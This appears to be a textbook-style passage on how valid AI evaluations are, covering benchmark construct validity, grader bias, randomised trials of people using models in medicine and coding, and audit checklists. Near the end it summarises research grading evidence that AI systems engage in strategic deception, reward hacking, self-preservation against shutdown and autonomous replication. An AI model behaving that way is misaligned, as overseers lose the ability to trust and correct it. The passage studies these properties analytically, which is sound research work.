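Borsboom could best reply that different networks can predict exactly the same correlations. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives an example with four tests, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.70, tests 3 and 4 also correlate at 0.70, and every other pair correlates at 0.42. One theory says there are two abilities, each accounting for 70% of the variation in its two tests, and that the abilities correlate at 0.6. Another says that a general ability accounts for 42% of the variation in all four tests, and that each pair also shares an unrelated skill that accounts for 28%. Both theories predict 0.70 within each pair (0.42 + 0.28 in the second) and 0.42 across pairs (0.7 × 0.6 in the first), so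 testing more models would not show which is right.

Researchers can retrain a model, which has no equivalent for a person's upbringing, and the Stanford AIMS Lab suggests using this to test causal claims. For example, if training a model on the skill behind tests 1 and 2 also raised its scores on tests 3 and 4, that would support the claim that the tests share a common ability. The results are rarely easy to interpret, because the training may also teach the model the test format, and a gain only on tests 1 and 2 might mean just that the training improved a skill specific to them. Still, retraining provides evidence that correlations can't. The causal account also explains most directly why a programming benchmark is worthless if models score well because they memorised its solutions. The scores may be stable and agree with other benchmarks that have leaked in the same way, but differences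 in programming ability didn't produce them.

Defenders of Messick and Kane can reply that a law firm choosing a model to check contracts needs a test that predicts how well the model will check them, not a theory of reasoning. The network account also covers little of what happens once a score has consequences. If a regulator requires a minimum score on a safety benchmark, developers may train their models to answer its questions without reducing the underlying risks. The network that justified the benchmark was accurate when the researchers drew it up, but the regulator's use of the score has changed what the score means. Freiesleben concedes that the network account will need ideas from Messick and Kane as legal and ethical uses become more important.

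The three accounts conflict less in practice than in theory. The Stanford chapter combines Borsboom's definition of validity with Messick's way of establishing it, which is to gather evidence for an interpretation. That seems sensible, and Freiesleben's network can help decide which correlations to look for. He is right that "reasoning" means little until someone says how it relates to other things. But even if all the predicted correlations are found, they support the interpretation only to the extent that there is evidence against other explanations for them.

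### Tests that share a bias

Tests may agree because they share a fault. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that agreement supports validity only when there is a good explanation of why the tests measure the intended property.

Suppose two tests of writing quality both use a language model as grader, and the grader gives longer answers higher scores. Each test's scores correlate at 0.5 with quality and at 0.7 with length, and length is uncorrelated with quality. The two tests will correlate at 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74, which looks like good convergent validity, but quality contributes only 0.25 of it. A third test that reflects quality equally well but isn't affected by length will correlate with each of the others at only 0.25. An evaluator who drops the test that correlates least with the others would discard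 the only one without the length bias.

Using tests with different weaknesses matters more than using many tests. Ten multiple-choice benchmarks from the same websites can agree because they share the same flaw. Two tests with different authors, sources, formats and graders have fewer flaws in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they measure the intended ability. If the evaluator suspects a particular bias, it is better to test for it directly, for instance by padding some answers with harmless repetition and checking whether the grader gives them higher marks.

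No set of tests can rule out every shared bias, including ones that nobody has thought of. Knowledge of the subject can partly make up for this. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software agrees closely with ophthalmologists, and biology provides a further reason to trust that agreement, because the disease visibly damages the retina. Nobody has an equally good account of what reasoning would look like in a language model's answers.

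### Whether models have the abilities that people have

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human abilities, and models' abilities may not fall into the same groups. The same problem arises when a model takes a single exam written for people, but here it affects the whole network. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the leaderboard's tasks into abilities from the theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge did not separate, which also suggests that models' abilities are grouped differently from people's, although crude benchmarks could have produced both results.

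*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which estimates abilities for AI models and people together, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. A single scale of difficulty can't represent this, because the order of difficulty of the questions depends on who is answering. The paper therefore uses four scales of ability instead of one.

Kearns concludes that researchers should start with models' scores and see which abilities emerge, instead of importing a human theory. Freiesleben would start with the human theory and revise it where necessary. He wants the technical meaning of "reasoning" to stay close to the ordinary one, which readers will assume anyway. This is a good reason to test the human theory on models, but it doesn't show that the theory is true of them. Factors that emerge from the scores have no meaning until someone names them, and that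 person will probably choose a word like "reasoning".

Some studies suggest that a model can be very good at reasoning and very bad at working memory, which would be strange in a person. This could mean that models can pass the reasoning test too easily without reasoning, that the memory test is unfair to models, or that the two abilities are separate in models. Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmarks first, because their designers are still learning how to validate them. That is reasonable once or twice, but if researchers always blame the benchmark, no result could count against the theory that the two abilities go together. They should revise the theory when the mismatch persists across well-made tests in several formats. A law firm then couldn't assume that a model with an excellent reasoning score will remember, on page 90 of a contract, how a term was defined on page 2.

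## Checking test results against use in practice

Suppose the law firm finds a model that can retain the contract's definition of a term from page 2 to page 90. Its clients will still get their advice from lawyers who consult the model, and those lawyers may upload the wrong draft, ask too narrow a question or disregard a correct answer. Most benchmarks test models without their users. To measure how much users affect the results, researchers have to give the model to people like them and compare their results with those of people who work without it.

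### The model's ability and the user's

"The model can do X" doesn't imply "people can do X using the model", or vice versa. Suppose Kevin never misjudges a Ming vase, but an auction house consults him only by telephone. The auction house still buys forgeries, because the assistant who describes each vase to him doesn't think to mention the mark on the base. Conversely, an illustrated catalogue of reign marks can't authenticate anything, but an assistant who owns one may catch forgeries they would otherwise have missed.

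People can also do many things without help, so a claim that a model is useful needs a comparison group. If assistants with the catalogue catch 80% of forgeries, the catalogue helped only if assistants without it catch fewer. The most reliable way to get a comparison group is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use the model, or for which tasks, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

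### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford-led trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

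The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

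| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

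Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants with a model were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if participants with a model succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded about 47% of the time.

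Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out something the model needed. Seven of those participants supplied more details later. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

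Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

The scoring rule may account for part of the gap. It counted an answer as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better under the same rule. List length also doesn't affect the scores for choosing a course of action, and the models were not very good at that even alone. The trial strongly supports the claim that these models can name a plausible condition from a complete description,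 but gives little support to the claim that they can tell people where to seek help.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results in the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of this mismatch must be noise, because the benchmark had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, but noise can't explain why the exam scores were nearly always higher.

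The writer of a medical exam question has already done much of the work of a consultation by choosing the relevant symptoms, putting them in medical language and leaving out most of the rest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the preformulation gap and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history agreed with the one finally accepted. A test that supplies a finished history therefore leaves out history-taking, one of the most important parts of diagnosis.

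Testing a model with simulated patients makes it hold a conversation, but the results can be a poor guide to how real people do with it. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Across scenarios, their success was unrelated to real people's success at naming conditions and only weakly related to their success at choosing a course of action. The simulated patients were also much too uniform, since real people vary in what they notice, what they think worth mentioning and whether they believe the answer. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

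A better benchmark could have revealed some of the gap. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. Accuracy fell to 83% when the models received a single message in a patient's words instead of a doctor's, and to 64% when they had a conversation. The remaining 30 points depend on what people did with the answers, which no collection of conversations can show. The first two drops, of 12 and 19 points, would be split differently if the steps came in a different order, and Raman and colleagues don't expect the same numbers elsewhere. Test designers can still use the breakdown, because they can collect real patients' messages fairly cheaply but would need to study people's decisions to measure the rest.

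### Later medical trials

Later trials suggest that the result depends heavily on who uses the model and who leads the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) let 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version left the user to lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and four interviewed the user before giving possible diagnoses. Among the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the clinician's. This fits the Oxford finding that people leave things out unless asked. However, the trial measured the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users concluded from them, and it had no group without AI.

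Users can also learn to use a model more effectively. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,113 people in China the same chatbot, but only half of them received short training videos on how to use it. Assessors then judged from the conversations how well each person understood their own health needs. The trained group averaged 2.95 and the other group 2.34.

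People with some medical knowledge may gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. A chatbot can also help without giving the patient a diagnosis. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with 2,069 patients in which a chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations then averaged 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4.

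A language model can improve the decisions clinicians record without measurably improving their patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Officers with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model, compared with 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

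The officers often didn't fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious warning and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of the cases and partly in another 57%. An evaluation of the advice alone would not have shown how often the officers followed it.

None of these trials repeats the Oxford comparison with newer models, so they don't show whether members of the public now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

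### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A natural standard for useful code is whether the project's maintainers would accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

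Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems and maintainers would accept its patches for 24.5% of the problems, its adjusted score is 24.5/0.68 = 36%, which is 24 points below its benchmark score. METR found an average gap of about that size (24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7). Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

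Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault or broke something else. Failure to fix the fault is evidence against the claim that the model can fix it, and shows that the tests were too lax. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which is evidence only against the broader claim that the model can write code the project would accept.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. Still, someone who expected a model that scored 60% to resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided would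 have been far too optimistic.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

The merge study is still about what models do by themselves. To find out what people do with them, METR had run a randomised trial a year earlier. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random for each task whether AI was allowed. Most developers who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

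$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the developers expected *S* to be −24%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted −39% and −38%. The estimate was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

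At the time, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. These scores are compatible with the trial's result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions were accepted. A model that fixes half of the faults it attempts can still slow down a developer who would have fixed them all quickly. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time.

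In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *S* was now −18% (from −38% to +9%) for the original developers and −4% (from −15% to +9%) for the new ones. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

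One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks like that and ten others that take ten hours either way. AI would cut the total from 300 hours to 120, a saving of 60%. If the developer submits only the other ten tasks, even a perfectly run trial will show no saving.

Asking developers directly avoids this problem. METR (2026) describes surveys as cheap and useful but flawed, mostly because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions. The developers who were slower with AI but thought they were faster are an example.

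### What a trial can establish

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a randomized controlled trial in this field as one that measures the causal effect of access to AI, or its use, on some outcome. A benchmark can't measure this effect because it has no human participants or comparison group. Usage records can't easily measure it either. If programmers who use AI finish more work, that may be because faster programmers adopted it first.

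But a trial has an operationalisation construct of its own. Someone has to choose what people will do and what counts as a good result, and these choices limit the conclusion just as they do for a benchmark:

| Trial | What people did | Main result measured | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario | Relevant condition named; right course of action | Real pain and worry; symptoms that a patient could check for |
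| Becker and colleagues | Worked on short tasks in projects they knew well | Hours taken | How tiring the work was; long tasks; unfamiliar projects |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treated the patients who came to the clinic | Treatment failure within 14 days | Benefits that take longer to appear |

The guidelines warn researchers about outcomes that are easy to score but don't match the ability in question. For instance, AI may raise an essay's mark by making it more fluent, without improving the reasoning the mark is supposed to reflect. Trials also have practical weaknesses that benchmarks don't. People in the control group may secretly use AI, and a developer may update the model halfway through. In the Kenya trial, a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI tool.

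A trial can also be too small for the question. The study in Kenya recorded too few deaths and hospital admissions to compare the groups properly, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a strict standard for new causal claims: a p-value below 0.005. This means that if AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance in fewer than one in 200 trials. The Oxford finding that people with a model were worse at naming conditions meets this standard, but the slowdown in METR's first trial doesn't, since its 95% interval comes within two percentage points of zero.

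Even a large, careful trial tests only one combination of people, tasks, setting and model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as information about that combination rather than about the effects of AI in general. A disappointing trial therefore doesn't refute a claim about the model's own ability. The Oxford participants' poor results are compatible with GPT-4o's 94.7%, and a hospital that wanted software to suggest conditions from complete, professionally written notes could reasonably give more weight to the 94.7%.

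### An old trial or a new benchmark

Trials take a long time. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5 and later models. A sceptic could argue that a good benchmark run this week on the current model will predict next year's use better than a trial of a model that hardly anyone still uses.

By early 2026, AI probably no longer slowed experienced developers down by 19%, even those in the original trial. The direction of this change was predictable from models' rising scores on programming benchmarks. But there was no sign of the original slowdown in benchmark scores, and experts who knew how well models were doing on benchmarks had forecast that AI would save developers nearly 40% of their time.

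In medicine, the case for relying on the benchmark is weaker, because neither exam scores nor results with simulated patients tracked results with real people. A benchmark can predict performance in use if researchers have measured how the two are related, as they did for the old and new ImageNet pictures by running dozens of models on both. The Oxford trial tested only three models, far too few to establish such a relationship. So the sceptic also needs trials to know whether a benchmark is good.

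The size of an effect found in a trial may change with the next model, but people will probably keep leaving out symptoms and passing over correct suggestions for some time. Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating in stages, starting with a benchmark, then testing the assumptions that separate it from real use, and updating the evaluation. An evaluator could give a new model the messages that the Oxford participants wrote and see whether it asks for the missing details. This takes hours rather than months, although the participants can't answer the new model's questions.

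The Oxford trial also helps to interpret the new result. Its models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and participants included it in their final answer about half of those times. If a new model mentioned one in 95% of conversations and people still used only half of the correct suggestions, about 48% of final answers would be right, roughly what the control group achieved with search engines and the National Health Service website. For the new model to do clearly better, people would also have to recognise and accept more of its correct suggestions, and it would take another trial to find out whether they do.

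## Auditing an evaluation from score to conclusion

Most readers of an evaluation can't run another trial to check it. They have a score, a conclusion and perhaps a paper, and must decide how much of the conclusion the score supports. Careful authors will already have done much of this work. Bean and colleagues recorded how often authors do so in a review of 445 benchmarks for language models.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

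The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, removed those that didn't seem to qualify, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each of these, an expert answered a fixed set of questions, called a coding scheme, about how the article defines what it measures, where its test questions come from, how it scores answers and how it supports its conclusions.

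| What the article contains | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A definition that is also widely agreed | About 41% |
| Only questions that were easy to get (convenience sampling) | 12.3% |
| Some questions of that kind | Another 27.0% |
| An uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 16.0% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
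| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

About 59% of the articles therefore had a contested definition or none. Convenience sampling was used in about 39%, but *EvalSafetyGap* quotes 27%, which leaves out the benchmarks that used only convenience sampling. The last row counts articles whose authors addressed validity, even if only by arguing that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones, so it doesn't measure how many benchmarks are valid.

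These shares are approximate. Two experts independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, disagreement between reviewers could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority. The search also did not cover benchmarks that companies published without peer review, or anything published after 2024.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

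1. Define what the benchmark measures, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as producing a particular format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused questions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some questions secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
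8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues audit GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Its creators wrote new questions, explained what they were testing and reported results over several runs. They didn't analyse the errors, and models later did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that using it as evidence of "logical reasoning" requires further justification.

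### Eight questions for a finished evaluation

Readers can't redesign the benchmark, so it helps to know which claim the result still supports if a check fails. The questions below reorganize the recommendations around that and add the limits of the setting. Each warning sign comes with a case in which it mattered.

| Question | Warning sign | Claim that still stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim? | It relies on an undefined word, as "the model can reason" does, or doesn't say which tools the model had | The model got this score on this test |
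| 2. Do the questions represent the ability? | The authors used whatever was available, such as a licensing exam in place of clinical work | The model can answer questions from this source |
| 3. Does the scoring accept all correct work and nothing else? | Nobody checked a sample of passes and failures; SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes that used a different name | The model's answers pass this scorer at this rate |
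| 4. Could a model pass without the ability? | The questions are public and nobody tried altered ones; GPT-4 had memorised the cause-effect pairs | The model gets these particular questions right |
| 5. Could a model fail despite having the ability? | One prompt, a tight limit on length, or refusals counted as errors, as with the scrambled AIME problems | The model failed under these conditions |
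| 6. Could the result be luck? | Few questions, no interval, or the best of many results | The success rate lies within a stated range |
| 7. Do other tests agree, and only the right ones? | The score agrees better with tests of something else, as BBQ's bias score did with reasoning | The score helps predict results on the tests it agrees with |
| 8. Does the conclusion go beyond the test? | It covers users, settings or models that nobody tested; medical exam scores did not predict how the Oxford participants would do | The claim holds for the model and setting tested |

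Checking in this order saves work, because a narrow interval around the score doesn't help if the test items don't represent the ability. If several checks fail, the only safe claim is one that would pass all of them. Question 4 matters most when the score is good, and question 5 when it is bad.

An auditor should also find out who paid for the test and who chose which results to publish. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that it had funded. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept their partnership secret until the model's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft also cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different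 models for different benchmarks to get better results.

A financial interest doesn't make a score wrong, but it is a reason not to give the authors the benefit of the doubt on things outsiders can't check, such as whether the model had seen the questions. The Llama 4 case fails question 1 because no single model had all the published scores.

### Ten pairs of Chinese artworks

Kevin's vase test has a real counterpart in *CARTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and Liaoning Normal University. The benchmark tests vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on Chinese art. In ConnoisseurPairs, one of its four tasks, the model sees an authentic work and an imitation of the same subject side by side and has to pick the authentic one. Ten models each attempted ten pairs. Three got six right, three got five and four got four.

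This result doesn't establish either that AI can't detect forgeries or that the best models have some skill at it, even though 60% is more than half.

The first limit on the claim is the kind of object tested. The benchmark as a whole includes ceramics, but this task seems to be about painting. The paper introduces the task with the long history of imitation in Chinese painting, and the prompt suggests looking at brushwork, ink layers and seals. Experts who analysed the errors used a questionnaire about the logic of Chinese painting and calligraphy. The description of the pairs doesn't mention porcelain, so the result is not evidence about whether a model could check the foot, glaze or reign mark of a Ming vase.

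Another task in the benchmark does cover ceramics, with questions about what an object shows or how it was made. The best model answered 79% of the ceramics questions correctly. Across all types of art, it answered only 56% correctly when asked to identify the likely period from the style, a task closer to what Kevin does. But a model that can date a genuine vase may also accept a good copy as genuine.

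The format also differs from an auction house's problem. The prompt specifies that exactly one of the two works is authentic, whereas Kevin sees one vase and doesn't know whether any of the day's vases are forged. Comparing two works is easier than judging one. Suppose a judge's impressions of how genuine each work is follow two bell curves of equal width, one for genuine works and one for imitations. A judge who picks the genuine work in 90% of pairs would then classify only 82% of single works correctly, if half of them are genuine.

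The scoring is sound because art specialists chose the pairs, using works with a stable provenance. It is harder to say whether an able judge could fail, because each model answered each pair only once, in response to one Chinese prompt, and no human experts attempted the same images. If experts using these images also got about six right, the images would be the likely cause. The specialists chose imitations that looked very similar to the originals, so the pairs are probably harder than an average sample of forgeries.

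Luck could also explain the score. A guesser gets at least six out of ten right 38% of the time. For a model that scores six out of ten, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 31% to 83%. The best of ten results is even weaker evidence. If ten people guessed independently, at least one would get six or more right 99% of the time, and seven or more 85% of the time.

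The test has some power to rule out real expertise, since a judge who judges 90% of such pairs correctly would score six or lower only 1.3% of the time. But a judge who gets 70% of them right would score exactly six 20.0% of the time, about as often as a guesser (20.5%). With 100 pairs, a score of 60% would have an interval of about 50% to 69%, just enough to suggest some skill.

Together, the models got 49 out of 100 answers right, but those answers cover only ten pairs. If one imitation is unusually good, all ten models may get that pair wrong, and their ten wrong answers would then provide little more information than one. The average could also hide one model with real skill, although no individual model's score suggests that.

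The models tested from OpenAI and Google were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than those companies' leading models. The researchers used the stronger GPT-5.2 to write questions for another task but did not test it on the pairs. The result is therefore very limited evidence of how well the best models available at the time would have done, and no evidence of how well later models would do.

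Ten vision-language models available by early 2026 were given one attempt each, with one prompt, at picking the authentic work from pairs of similar Chinese artworks, probably paintings. At most, the evidence supports roughly the conclusion that none of them showed it could do this more often than by guessing, and that it is unlikely any of them would get nine in ten such pairs right under those conditions.

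The paper is similarly cautious. It calls the task a diagnostic stress test, warns against using it to rank models, and says the task doesn't support decisions about real authentication. It does suggest that current models struggle with the cues connoisseurs use. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't show which cues the models missed, and the paper describes its experts' analysis of the errors as preliminary.

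If a later model gets all ten right, luck will be a poor explanation, since a guesser does that once in 1,024 tries. The auditor should then turn to question 4. The authentic works may be well known, and the model might recognise them from photographs in its training data. The prompt includes an instruction to use only visible evidence, but nobody can enforce it. New pairs with little-known originals would be a better check.

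### Grading the evidence on loss of control

The same method works for a whole body of safety research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) grades 19 studies that bear on whether developers could lose the ability to predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. It looks at eight properties that earlier writers have treated as necessary for such a loss of control, such as strategic deception.

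They took three kinds of validity from *Measurement to Meaning* and wrote questions for each:

- Construct validity: does the study define the property clearly, do its results agree with other measures of it, and could they reflect a different property?
- Content validity: does the test miss important parts of the property or overemphasise others, and do unrelated factors affect the results?
- External validity: are the models, tasks and conditions narrow or unrealistic, did the researchers' choice of prompts shape the outcome, and might the model have behaved differently because it recognised the test?

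Three authors independently graded each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority decided. Some studies cover several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property. A single "insufficient" makes a finding "speculative". If no grade is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the finding is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its direction. The remaining findings are "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". A property's overall grade depends on which direction dominates among its findings.

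| Property | Findings for and against | Overall grade | Grade with stricter and more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting autonomously) | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
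| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own situation) | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible; weakly plausible |
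| Strategic deception | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible; highly plausible |

No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. In one experiment on self-preservation, for example, the model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act, so it may have been solving the puzzle it was given. The experiment fails question 4 because the behaviour has this other explanation. One study of whether models know when they are being evaluated was rated "insufficient" for construct validity, because its models might have recognised questions from public benchmarks, which requires only memory.

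The individual grades are rough. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That measure tends to be low when most ratings are the same, and 79% of these were "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. The raters may also have seen AI-generated lists of possible problems with each study before scoring, so their judgements may not have been entirely independent. Stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, as the last column of the table shows. The shortage of realistic tests is a much firmer finding than any one grade.

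The rule for combining studies is also less suited to claims that some system can do something, since one genuine success is enough to establish them. Under this rule, autonomous replication is "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and one found evidence against. Neither study demonstrated sustained replication without human help, but some systems had completed parts of the process. That finding is more useful than the label "speculative" to someone who has to decide what to monitor.

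Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and several of the properties were becoming more pronounced. Better evidence on the most dangerous properties may also be unobtainable, because it would be irresponsible to run a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape its developer's control. A regulator who waited for every grade to reach "highly plausible" could therefore wait forever, even if the danger were real. On the other hand, the evidence was weak even though Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

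### What official texts require

Regulators have begun to write such requirements into official documents. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models that could pose systemic risks. Signing the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

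The code defines "high scientific and technical rigour" in model evaluations as a combination of three things:

- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of shortcomings that could undermine them. Developers might show this with large enough samples, by keeping test data out of training, by running the test again under different conditions, and by reading the model's outputs closely.
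- External validity means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These examples cover much of what an auditor would ask about contamination, other explanations, luck and setting, but the glossary has no separate entry for construct validity. A bias benchmark like BBQ could have a large sample, secret questions and perfectly repeatable results and still mostly measure how well models read. Checking whether scores predict behaviour outside the test would expose this only if the check looked at biased behaviour in particular.

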